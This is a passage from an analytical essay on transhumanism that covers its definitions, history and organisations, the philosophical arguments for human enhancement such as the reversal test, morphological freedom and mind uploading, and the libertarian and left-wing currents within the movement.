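# Transhumanism: its claims, its critics on the left and right, and its ties to technology entrepreneurs

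## What transhumanism is and where it came from

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to overcome basic human limits, such as ageing, with technology. Transhumanists hope for much longer healthy lives, better memory and reasoning, and more control over their own bodies and moods. Some expect people to eventually change so much that the word "human" no longer quite fits. The idea has old roots, but the organised movement dates from about 1990, when a few writers in California gave it a name, a magazine and a set of principles. The movement has always been small, but its ideas have spread far beyond its members.

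### Definitions

In 1990 Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, published a definition of transhumanism that later ones build on. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More's later overview, repeats it. The definition describes transhumanism as "philosophies of life" whose adherents want to use science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations", guided by "life-promoting principles and values". More deliberately used the plural because his own philosophy, extropianism, is one of several.

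More also reads the word in two ways. "Trans-humanism" emphasizes its roots in the humanism of the Enlightenment, which trusted reason, science and progress and refused to wait for supernatural help. "Transhuman-ism" emphasizes going beyond that humanism. Humanists have relied on education and culture to improve people, whereas transhumanists would also alter the body and brain. More adds that progress is possible and desirable but never inevitable.

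The second standard definition comes from the Transhumanist FAQ, which close to a hundred people helped to write from the late 1990s onwards, and whose current version is online as *What is Transhumanism?* The first part of the definition describes a movement of people who affirm that "fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason" is both possible and desirable, above all by developing technologies that end ageing and greatly raise human capacities, and by making them widely available. The second part describes the study of the promises, dangers and ethics of such technologies, which a bioethicist who rejects the movement's claims could also pursue. In ordinary use, "transhumanism" means the movement.

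A posthuman is a being, perhaps descended from humans, whose capacities greatly exceed what any present human can have. The FAQ describes three possible kinds: an artificial intelligence, an "upload" (a human mind transferred to a computer), and a biological human profoundly changed by many small modifications. According to the FAQ, nobody can become posthuman at present, which is the main reason transhumanists are so interested in life extension and in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. A "transhuman" is somebody between human and posthuman, but the FAQ describes the term as too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine and computers already qualify.

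### The Transhumanist Declaration

The nearest thing to a creed is a text of eight short points. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), in *The Transhumanist Declaration*, were a group of 22 that included More and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce. Various hands revised their text over the years, and the board of Humanity+, the movement's main organisation, adopted the present version in March 2009. In summary:

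1. Science and technology will deeply affect humanity. People may be able to escape ageing, the weaknesses of their own minds, suffering they have not chosen, and life on a single planet.
2. Most of humanity's potential is still unrealised, and some possible futures would be wonderful for enhanced human beings.
3. New technologies also bring grave risks, especially through misuse. In some realistic scenarios people lose most or all of what they value, whether drastically or by subtle steps. "Not all change is progress."
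4. These prospects need research and careful deliberation, in forums where people can argue constructively and under a social order capable of responsible decisions.
5. Some work is urgent and deserves heavy funding: reducing existential risks, preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom.
6. Policymakers should weigh opportunities and risks alike, respect individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere, and consider what the present generation owes to future ones.
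7. The well-being of all sentient beings matters, including animals and any artificial minds or modified forms of life that may one day exist.
8. Individuals should have wide personal choice over technologies that might change them, from memory aids and life extension to reproductive techniques and cryonics.

Points 3 to 5 of the Transhumanist Declaration concern danger and how to handle it, though newcomers tend to expect little beyond point 8, which supports personal choice over enhancement. The declaration's first funding priority is reducing existential risk. Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Point 6 commits transhumanists to solidarity as well as liberty. Point 7 extends moral concern well past the human species, which is unusual in a manifesto for human improvement.

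The Declaration's wording is also more cautious than the movement's reputation suggests. The drafters "envision the possibility" of overcoming ageing, but they give no dates and do not promise success. Point 8 would permit people to modify themselves without obliging anyone to. This is close to what transhumanists call morphological freedom, the claimed right to change one's own body as one wishes or to leave it unchanged. The Declaration does not address who should pay for enhancement or how far governments should regulate it, and libertarian and left-wing transhumanists disagree on those questions. It may omit them because it was a consensus statement, as Bostrom (2005) describes it in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*.

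### Therapy and enhancement

Point 8 mostly covers enhancement, meaning interventions that raise capacities above the normal or healthy level, whereas therapy restores them to that level. Humanity+ wants people to be, in its slogan, "better than well".

Erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells, illustrates the difference between therapy and enhancement. Patients with failing kidneys produce too little of it and become anaemic, so doctors inject a synthetic version as therapy to bring their blood count back to normal. A healthy racing cyclist who injects the same drug to carry more oxygen than a healthy body normally would is using it for enhancement. The distinction depends on the person's condition before and after taking the drug.

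Vaccines are harder to classify. A child who receives a measles vaccine is not ill and gains a resistance it did not have before, so the vaccine improves on health if the baseline is the child's own earlier state. But the vaccine is meant to prevent a disease, and people who recover from measles have the same kind of immunity, so the child stays within the normal human range. If the baseline is "the normal or healthy level", the vaccine looks like preventive medicine. A future gene therapy that made people immune to every virus would not, because it would take them outside that range.

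Ageing also makes it harder to distinguish therapy from enhancement, because decline is normal at eighty. A treatment that gave an eighty-year-old the heart of a thirty-year-old would put the patient far above the norm for that age but still within the norm for the species. Radical life extension, the lengthening of healthy life far beyond today's maximum of about 120 years, would exceed both norms. It counts as therapy only for those who consider ageing itself a disease.

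Transhumanists often use "enhancement" loosely. The FAQ lists exercise, study skills, education, vitamins and coffee among the enhancement options already available. The stricter sense, which excludes therapy, matters politically. Bostrom observes that bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature, accept medicine but tend to object to uses that go beyond therapy.

### What transhumanism is not

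In universities, the word "posthuman" often means something different from what transhumanists mean by it. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, complained that it had become an umbrella term for many different movements, which confused experts and lay readers alike. Readers most easily mistake critical posthumanism for transhumanism. Critical posthumanists question the central place of "the human" in Western thought. Rosi Braidotti, one of their leading philosophers, wants to get beyond the humanist picture of "Man" as the unique and superior form of life.

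Critical posthumanists treat transhumanism partly as an object of study. In *Critical Posthumanism*, the cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter describes a widespread desire to leave the human-centred view of the world behind. He uses "transhumanism" for one expression of that desire, the hope of transcending the human condition, usually by shedding the body. He is also suspicious of another expression, the temptation for humans to "argue themselves out of the picture" just when their own civilisation has changed the climate. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), on Herbrechter's website, calls for people to go on "decentring" the human while still accepting a special responsibility for humans.

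A transhumanist typically wants to keep the values of Enlightenment humanism and change the human body, while a critical posthumanist wants to revise those values and the concept of the human. Each side can find the other's use of "posthuman" perverse. The FAQ rejects as confused the idea that people could become posthuman merely by thinking about themselves differently, since the change would take radical modification of their brains and bodies. But neither camp treats human nature as fixed or confines moral concern to human beings.

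### From Huxley to Humanity+

Bostrom and More both trace transhumanism back centuries. They cite Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, the Renaissance philosopher who in 1486 imagined God telling Adam to choose his own form, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who speculated in the 1790s that the human lifespan might lengthen without definite limit. More adds Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote popular essays on artificial wombs, genetic improvement, bionic implants and the settlement of space. More calls such figures precursors or "proto-transhumanists", though none of them belonged to a movement of that name.

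The word "transhumanism" seems to have been coined twice. Bostrom writes that Julian Huxley, a biologist, advocate of eugenics and the first director-general of UNESCO, appears to have used it first. In *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), Huxley proposed it as a label for the belief that the human species as a whole could transcend itself, with "man remaining man". That qualification separates Huxley from many later transhumanists, who are willing for man to become something else. More says that the modern movement coined the word independently and that Huxley's essay came to light only years later. More has a personal interest in this claim, but it is compatible with Bostrom's history. Bostrom credits Huxley with the word and More with the first definition in the modern sense.

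Robert Ettinger, the founder of the cryonics movement, used the term "transhuman" in *Man into Superman* (1972). F. M. Esfandiary, a writer who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York and later changed his name to FM-2030, used it the same year. For him it was short for "transitional human", someone whose habits and technology marked a step towards posthumanity. The signs included prostheses, plastic surgery, constant travel, androgyny and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever explained why someone who has had a nose job and flies often should be closer to posthumanity than anyone else.

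The first transhumanist organisation, the Extropy Institute, grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that More and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, launched in 1988. Bell had coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. The magazine published More's 1990 essay, and the first version of More's principles came out the same year. Bostrom dates the institute to 1992, though Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path* (2024) gives 1990. Bostrom thinks the institute's email list, which began in 1991, mattered even more than its conferences because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there.

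Early extropianism was largely libertarian. One of its principles was "spontaneous order", which More later replaced with "open society". By 1998, More was describing extropianism in *The Extropian Principles* as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking, which allowed for others.

Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to be more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The Declaration and the FAQ were its founding documents. After a meeting in 2001, the association adopted a constitution, incorporated as a non-profit, and made the sociologist James Hughes its secretary. Bostrom reports that by 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It later took the name Humanity+. The Extropy Institute closed in 2004 according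 to Humanity+, or in 2006 according to other accounts.

### The organisations today

Humanity+ is now a small organization. Its tax filings, in ProPublica's *Humanity Plus Inc*, show revenue of $263,171 in the year to June 2025, slightly higher spending, net assets of $12,943 and no salaries. Revenue was $35,907 the year before. Since 2017 it has varied between about $27,000 and $435,000 a year, as is typical of organizations that depend on a few large gifts.

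No current membership figure for Humanity+ is public, but its dues allow a rough estimate. Cause IQ's *Humanity Plus* lists $10,699 in dues for the year to June 2024, which equals about 107 memberships at the current price of $100 a year. The comparison with the 3,000 members of 2005 is loose, since the older figure may have included people who paid nothing, but it hardly suggests growth.

Humanity+ is still active. It runs online debates, supports the TransVision conferences and has sponsored longevity meetings in South Africa and coding lessons in Ethiopia. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and one of the movement's founding figures, stepped down as executive director in 2024, and Edward Hudgins, who has a background in public policy, took over. There are also signs of strain. The organisation's *Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications* still lists a summit planned for 2024 as a future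 event.

Much of the movement's activity is elsewhere. The Russian Transhumanist Movement claims more than 5,000 members, though the figure is undated. The Mormon Transhumanist Association has held regular meetups through 2026 and a conference in April. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank founded in 2004, co-sponsored a conference in London in September 2026. In a talk there, *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) said the central political question was now "how to assert democratic control" over technology.

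## The case for enhancing human beings

The drafters of the Transhumanist Declaration endorsed enhancement and a wide freedom to choose it, but eight short points left them little room to argue for either. The arguments are in longer essays that several of them wrote separately. Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Health, understanding and the capacity to enjoy life and care for others are good for the people who have them.
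2. Greater capacities of these kinds would be better still, including capacities that no human being can reach today.
3. Human nature is a stage in evolution, and people owe it no loyalty for its own sake.
4. Technology can raise human capacities, or some day could, at a risk and cost worth bearing.
5. Adults have a right to change their own bodies and minds, and a right to leave them alone.
6. So people should develop enhancement technologies, and adults should be free to use or refuse them.

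The case for enhancement depends mostly on the claim that increasing human capacities beyond their present range would keep making lives better. Few people dispute that health and understanding are good. Denying that human nature deserves loyalty removes an objection to enhancement but gives nobody a reason to change. Whether technology can provide greater capacities is an empirical question with a different answer for each technology. A right to modify one's body would make it wrong to stop people from doing so, even if they gained nothing by it. Without the claim about greater capacities, transhumanism would amount to ordinary medicine plus tolerance for people with unusual bodies.

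### Human nature

More writes that transhumanists see human nature as imperfect and "not as having any claim on our allegiance". In his view, evolution produced it without foresight, and it is one stage in a longer process. He calls the body a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering. He also holds that humans, animals and machines with similar levels of sentience, intelligence and personhood have similar moral status. Someone who changed enough to stop being human would therefore not lose moral standing.

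The fact that human beings evolved without foresight does not prove much by itself. Coral reefs also formed without foresight, and most people think they are worth keeping. More's argument depends on the further claim that whatever is valuable in human nature is valuable for what it does for the people who have it, so they may keep the good parts and change the rest. Critics who base human dignity on a shared human nature reject that claim.

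Kahane and Savulescu (2015) argue in *Normal Human Variation* that evolution, environment and social pressure set the levels of the bodily states that underlie human capacities, and that none of these influences is directed at what people value. Present levels are therefore probably not the best ones by the standard of those values, and people have some reason to change them by morally permissible means, raising them in some cases and lowering them in others. Kahane and Savulescu allow that a present level may be useful and far from random.

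Unlike More, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who later worked at Oxford, appeals to human nature to defend enhancement. In *Morphological Freedom* (2001), he argues that people have always wanted to define and remake themselves, so forbidding self-change would itself go against human nature. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, he later acknowledged a paradox in this argument. If openness to change is the core of human nature, it becomes the one trait that people may not change. More avoids the paradox by not relying on human nature, but he then cannot use it to support enhancement.

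### Goods beyond the human range

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) compares human beings with chimpanzees, which lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendship. Humans have biological limits too, he argues, so there are probably ways of thinking, feeling and relating to others that people cannot experience or even imagine. Some of these may be extremely valuable. Education and reflection cannot make them accessible, because both work within the limits of the human brain. People therefore have a reason to develop technology that would let them explore these possibilities.

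Bostrom has in mind limits on human thought like our inability to picture a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read and remember every book in the Library of Congress. He does not mean that posthuman thoughts would be logically inexpressible.

Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value to explain how goods that nobody can imagine could be good for people alive now. On this theory, something is a value for a person if and only if the person would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible deliberation. A good can therefore be a value for someone who has never heard of it. Transhumanists need not ask people to replace their values with alien ones, because some of the values people already hold may be attainable, or even recognisable, only with better faculties.

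Lewis's theory gives Bostrom's argument less support than it needs. To become perfectly acquainted with a posthuman good, a person might first have to acquire posthuman faculties, and those could change what the person wants to want. It is unclear why the judgment of someone with different dispositions should count for the original person. The chimpanzee comparison also doesn't show how many of the unexplored possibilities are good and how many are dreadful. Bostrom elsewhere concedes that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are. The argument supports only small steps, and Bostrom himself recommends a "careful, incremental exploration".

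In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) considers three capacities that technology might raise to posthuman levels: healthspan (the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. He argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive, there is some posthuman way of living that it could be good for them to grow into. Both claims are modest, since they could be true even if most posthuman lives were miserable. Bostrom sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society.

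Bostrom's main evidence is what people already want. For healthspan, the argument depends on whether longer lives are good. For cognition, he notes that people spend heavily on education and regret a bad night's sleep because it dulls them. These examples show only that people want small improvements, so he also considers the gifted. Talented musicians are likely to work harder at music than people with no ear for it. Extra ability, unlike extra money, does not seem to lose value as a person gains more of it. People with a high capacity are the best judges of what more of it would be worth, and they want more. Bostrom infers that gains would probably stay worthwhile past the top of the human range.

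This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the most important premise, but it is weak. Bostrom says it rests on anecdote and personal observation. He also notes that the gifted may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with, in which case their eagerness is little evidence of the value of further gains in ability. Money and fame could also explain their eagerness. Bostrom speculates that gifted people would still work harder at their talents in lifelong solitary confinement, with instruments and books but no audience. He may be right, but nobody has tested this, and even a solid trend within the human range would give only some reason to expect the same beyond it.

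Emotion is harder still, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom compares present-day humans to children who cannot see why adults make a fuss about romantic love. But in a survey of students that Sandberg cites, between 35 and 54 per cent were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness, while only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. The students seem to have wanted to improve their abilities without changing who they were.

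### The reversal test

Since nobody can yet sample a posthuman life, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord (2006) ask who bears the burden of proof. In *The Reversal Test*, they imagine a safe and affordable way to raise people's intelligence, and consider only whether the long-run consequences would be good. Many critics predict bad ones, such as boredom, deadlier weapons, fiercer competition or wider inequality. Nobody can calculate such consequences, so both sides rely on intuition. Bostrom and Ord suspect that the critics' intuitions are distorted by status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

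Psychologists and economists have found this bias in many other settings. In one study, researchers asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups already happened to have the service that suited them. Such studies do not show that the bias causes opposition to enhancement, and Bostrom and Ord treat them only as a reason to suspect that it does. They also acknowledge that opponents could accuse them of a bias towards novelty.

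The reversal test is meant to settle which suspicion is justified. Under the test, anyone who thinks that raising intelligence a little would make things worse must also consider whether lowering it a little would make things better. Few people believe it would, and a critic who doesn't must hold that a small change in either direction would do harm.

A critic who holds that the overall consequences would be worse if average intelligence were either slightly higher or slightly lower is claiming that today's average is a local optimum. There are usually few such optima, and at almost any other level a small change in one direction would be an improvement. It would be a remarkable coincidence if today's average happened to be an optimum, unless something explains it, so the critic must explain why it is better than the levels just above and below it. Bostrom and Ord regard failure to do so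 as a reason to suspect bias, though it does not prove that enhancement would be good.

The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, because natural selection would have weeded out worse ones. Bostrom and Ord deny that the same holds for intelligence. Modern life rewards literacy and long abstract concentration far more than life on the savanna did. Large brains use a lot of energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head until caesareans eased the constraint. The right combination of mutations for higher intelligence may also never have arisen. And evolution favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make their lives better.

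A better reply to the reversal test is that enhancement is risky. A critic may grant that the present level of intelligence is not the best possible and still oppose changing it, because nobody knows which changes would be improvements and a mistake could do great harm. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty counts against change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that people imagine losses more vividly than gains. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to acquire human intelligence could not have foreseen poetry or humour. Smarter people might also be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters. The *Australopithecus* example is less reassuring than they suggest, since human intelligence also led to nuclear weapons. Whether the expected gains are larger depends on the particular enhancement, and the reversal test cannot settle that.

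The difficulty of making a change can also justify keeping things as they are. The metric system is better than American units, but switching might be more trouble for the United States than it is worth. A cleverer population might need new school curricula and harder games, and parents might struggle with children much brighter than themselves. Bostrom and Ord reply that such difficulties are temporary, while the benefits last. They accept that this reply does not always work. If everyone were four inches taller, clothes, vehicles and buildings would fit badly, with no obvious benefit, so it makes sense to leave average height alone.

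### The double reversal test

Weighing one-time drawbacks against lasting benefits again relies on intuition, so Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to check it. In their example, a poison that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to offset the damage, and surely people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will recover from the damage, keep the benefit of the therapy and become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add fresh poison to the water to prevent this, yet critics of enhancement call the same outcome bad.

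The thought experiment distinguishes two meanings of "the status quo": the present level of intelligence, and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. In ordinary debates about enhancement, doing nothing keeps intelligence at its present level. When doing nothing would instead let intelligence rise, few people care much about preserving the present level. The difficulties of adjusting to a cleverer population, and the social risks, are much the same whether the gain comes from a new therapy or from a poison wearing off. Anyone who would let the poison wear off has already judged that the gain justifies those difficulties and risks.

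This is probably the best argument for modest cognitive enhancement, though it has weak points. Poisoning the water may seem absurd mainly because it breaks a rule against harming people, rather than because of its consequences. Bostrom and Ord concede that the two situations may differ in this way, and claim only that their expected consequences don't differ enough to matter. They also stipulate that the therapy is safe, which people who had taken it for years would know but a society considering a new treatment would not.

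The tests also support small changes much better than large ones. Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide stretch of the curve more plausibly contains a peak. A transhumanist could apply the test to one small increase at a time, but would have to reassess at each new level, and at some point the curve may turn down. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

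### Attachment to what exists

A critic might also want to keep things as they are without thinking them optimal. G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with a hypothetical in which Michelangelo could have destroyed his *David* and used its uniquely rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that he should have left *David* alone, because valuing a thing means more than valuing the amount of beauty it contains. Cohen himself applied the idea to enhancement, imagining a man who gradually replaces defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. He called the scene "ghastly".

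Someone with Cohen's bias could answer the reversal test, since they would oppose change in either direction without claiming that the present level is best. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, though people should still mourn what they lose. Pugh and colleagues also point out that the intuition is weaker if the *Eve* has just been finished and must be replaced by a still better statue. They conclude that much of the attachment to *David* comes from its long history with its admirers. They find no general objection to enhancement in Cohen, although they think he gives reasons to care about how people pursue it. His view may even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human features.

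In the case of the poisoned water supply, almost nobody would regret that the poison was wearing off, but anyone who valued the present level of intelligence for its own sake would have to. This helps to show that people are attached to one another, and to characters and relationships that a moderate rise in intelligence might leave intact. Cohen's bias therefore counts most strongly against replacing people. Bostrom agrees on that point. He considers a case in which six billion new people, very similar to the existing ones, replace them instantly and painlessly, and says that everyone should resist it because human beings are not disposable.

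### Minds in another medium

The larger changes that transhumanists hope for, of which uploading is the hardest case, raise the question of whether the same person would still exist afterward. Bostrom thinks that people can survive a great deal of change. Education can transform a mind, and nobody counts that as a death. Adding capacities while keeping most of a person's memories, activities and feelings threatens identity less than brain damage does.

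Most transhumanists think a mind could in principle survive in another medium, because they accept functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Any material that fills the role will do, much as a clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal. Identity theorists, by contrast, hold that each mental state is identical to a specific state of the brain.

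Some critics accuse transhumanists of dualism, the belief that mind and body are separate things. More replies that these critics have confused dualism with functionalism, the view that a mind needs no particular body but must always have some physical form. He imagines gradually replacing someone's neurons with synthetic parts that support the same level of cognitive function. Thought and behaviour would continue throughout, and it is hard to identify a neuron whose replacement would end the mind. More concludes only that the same mind and personality "might persist".

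Uploading also requires what Bostrom calls "a computational view of the mind", which he assumes when he introduces the idea. On this view, a computer that replicated the brain's computations in enough detail would have the mind as well. A functionalist can reject that view, because the causal roles that make up a mind may need physical parts that actually fill them. Just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a program does not supply those parts merely by describing them.

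Functionalism, as a theory of what mental states are, also does not settle what makes someone the same person over time. Bostrom counts back-up copies among the advantages of being an upload. But if two copies with the same memories run at once, they cannot both be the original person. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to wake up inside the computer themselves, though it may not trouble people who think survival means having a successor with the right memories and character.

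If functionalism is false and consciousness depends on living tissue, an upload might behave just as the person used to and feel nothing. In that case, the procedure would have killed the patient while appearing to succeed. Questioning the upload would not reveal this, since its answers would be the same either way. Transhumanists would have to give up uploading and back-ups, and probably the hope of conscious beings made wholly of software. They could still pursue drugs, gene therapies, longer lives, implants that leave most of the brain in place, and cryonics that revives the original brain. The arguments from unexplored goods and the reversal tests would be unaffected, because neither depends on functionalism.

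### Morphological freedom

Sandberg argues for a right to choose or refuse enhancement, which the benefits of enhancement alone do not establish. He tries to derive this right, known as morphological freedom, from rights that most people already accept. He begins with the right to life, a right not to have others prevent one's survival. Protecting life has little point without a chance of happiness, so people also have a right to seek happiness. They disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it, so they need freedom to act on their own views. Freedom is worthless to someone whose body others can threaten or coerce, so people have a right to their own bodies. If someone's pursuit of happiness requires a bodily change, such as dyeing their hair or changing sex, the rights to freedom and to their own body together imply a right to make it. Sandberg extends this to the brain because,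 he argues, freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity.

The steps in the argument up to control of one's own body are hard to reject. The last step supports a presumption in favour of bodily change, though other considerations might outweigh it. In 2001 Sandberg denied that they could, writing that overruling someone's morphological freedom is never acceptable. A critic in The New Atlantis called the concept an attempt to push the tenets of modern liberalism "to their furthest logical extreme", which seems a fair description of Sandberg's version.

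In the later chapter, Sandberg writes that other moral duties limit the freedom to modify oneself, and that its boundaries depend on what justifies it. If it rests on autonomy, people have no right to changes that undermine their autonomy. If it rests on their interests, it would rarely cover permanently lowering their intelligence. Either way, the phrase "according to one's desires" in his definition allows too much.

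The right to refuse change is equally central. Sandberg thinks protection against coercive medicine is possibly the most compelling reason to accept morphological freedom. He imagines a health official in a country with a national health service who wants to save money by curing disabled people. Many would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and self-image around their disability and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. Even if compulsion were banned, the official could still denounce those who refused as irresponsible and wasteful, so they also need legal protection from discrimination and a public ethic that accepts different bodies. In *Re: Morphological Freedom*, a message to an email list, Sandberg (2001) reported that some self-described transhumanists had angered disabled people by rejecting the right to remain disabled.

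The right to refuse also conflicts with the idea, which Sandberg finds in thinkers such as Fedorov and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that humanity has some duty to approach posthumanity. Under such a duty, people who hesitated would be failing their species, and changes in the wrong direction would be impermissible. Sandberg concludes that this duty cannot be the basis for an open-ended freedom.

### Duties to help, and children

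Using terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, Sandberg describes morphological freedom as a liberty to alter one's body, joined to a claim that others not interfere but not to a claim to their assistance. If somebody wants green skin, he says, nobody has the right to prevent it or a duty to support it. The right therefore obliges no one to pay for an enhancement, carry it out or fund the research behind it. He adds that compassion may create an obligation to help, but that obligation would exist without the right.

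Gregor Wolbring, a scholar of disability, objects that a mere right to be left alone favours people who already function well, because they tend to define which abilities count. Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, argues that genuine consent requires trustworthy information and things like a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. Carrico's objection is more troublesome, since somebody who accepts an implant because no employer will hire people without one has not chosen freely in the sense that Sandberg's derivation assumes. Sandberg treats both objections as part of a familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over resources, which underrates Carrico's argument about what the freedom requires in order to exist.

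The claim that greater capacities would make life better is a firmer basis for a duty to help others than the right to enhance oneself. Bostrom holds that everybody should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman, for reasons that include fairness and solidarity. He adds that 150,000 people die every day without that opportunity, and takes this as a reason to develop the technology quickly. If posthuman lives would be as good as he believes, anyone who could make them widely available at reasonable cost has a strong reason to do so, which the right alone does not provide.

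A right over one's own body cannot justify altering someone else's, even one's child's. Sandberg limits his case to informed, consenting adults and sets aside "pre-persons" and mentally ill people as difficult special cases. Sloat objects in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy* that an absolute freedom to modify oneself could endanger future generations. This objection is strong when a change is heritable, because the adult would also be choosing for descendants who never consented.

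Parents who want to choose a child's traits therefore need a separate argument, based on the child's interests or their own authority as parents. Bostrom and Ord supply part of one when they argue that, if it would be worse for newborns to have less mental capacity, critics must explain why the present distribution is the best available. But this argument concerns only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord admit that their tests cannot fully address a charge they attribute to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that the living would exercise a kind of tyranny over the unborn.

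## Libertarian and left-wing transhumanists

Sandberg's right to change one's own body does not settle who should pay for a change, or who should decide whether a treatment is safe enough to sell. Transhumanists agree on most goals, but they have argued about both questions since the 1990s. Sandberg remarked in 1994 that transhumanism has no fixed political niche, because people connect it to the politics they already hold. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) starts from that remark and divides the movement into libertarian, liberal-democratic, fascist and radical democratic currents. Hughes was an officer of the World Transhumanist Association at the time and wanted its left wing to grow, so his unflattering portrait of the extropians may be somewhat biased.

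### Markets and spontaneous order

In 1991 *Extropy* published an essay by Bell on "privately produced law", the economist David Friedman's idea that competing firms could supply the legal services that states now monopolise. More contributed a companion piece, "Order Without Orderers". Both essays drew on Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets coordinate knowledge that is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could gather.

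Hayek's argument has some force when applied to enhancement. Nobody yet knows which enhancements are worth having, and people want different things from their bodies. If adults decide for themselves which to try, others can copy the successes and avoid the failures, but if a government chooses one enhancement for everybody, its mistakes affect everybody too. Extropians added that a state strong enough to provide enhancement could also forbid it.

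The extropians' position was weakest on what would happen to everyone else. When the roboticist Hans Moravec, who sat on their board, was asked about the social consequences of intelligent robots, he called the consequences "largely irrelevant" because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

More himself moved towards the centre. In his revised principles of 2000 he endorsed the rule of law and called freedom without responsibility "an adolescent's demand for license". He denied that extropianism was libertarian, and thought it compatible with several kinds of liberal society but not with theocracy or dictatorship. His followers moved less. In a poll of the extropian email list in February and March 2002, which Hughes cites, 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and another 15 per cent chose other options, mostly versions of the minimal state.

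### The proactionary principle

More's most influential contribution to policy was the proactionary principle, which he proposed in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. In a well-known 1998 version of the precautionary principle, scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, held that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also held that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof.

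More reverses that burden. He values the freedom to innovate in itself and asks those who would restrict a technology to justify doing so. He wants them to weigh the benefits lost to a ban or delay as carefully as the harms prevented, rely on evidence instead of public alarm, and choose measures in proportion to the likely damage. His main complaint is that advocates of precaution consider only the dangers of acting. If a regulator approves a drug that kills a hundred people, the victims can be identified, but nobody can identify the thousand who died while a good drug waited for approval.

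This is a sound objection to strict forms of precaution. It has less force against the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage, and so already requires counting the costs of those measures. The two principles differ most over harms that are unlikely, enormous and permanent. With such harms, an error in the estimated odds can matter more than everything else in the calculation, and no one can learn from the mistake afterwards. The Transhumanist Declaration gives these risks priority. More's principle works best for technologies whose dangers fall mainly on the adults who choose them, which covers many enhancements but not engineered viruses.

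The principle does not require a small state. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick and co-author of a book on the principle, thinks that people who experiment on themselves may need public insurance. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, Fuller (2016) compares a universal basic income to bankruptcy law because it would let people try a new way of being without bearing the consequences for ever if the attempt went wrong.

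### Democratic control and public provision

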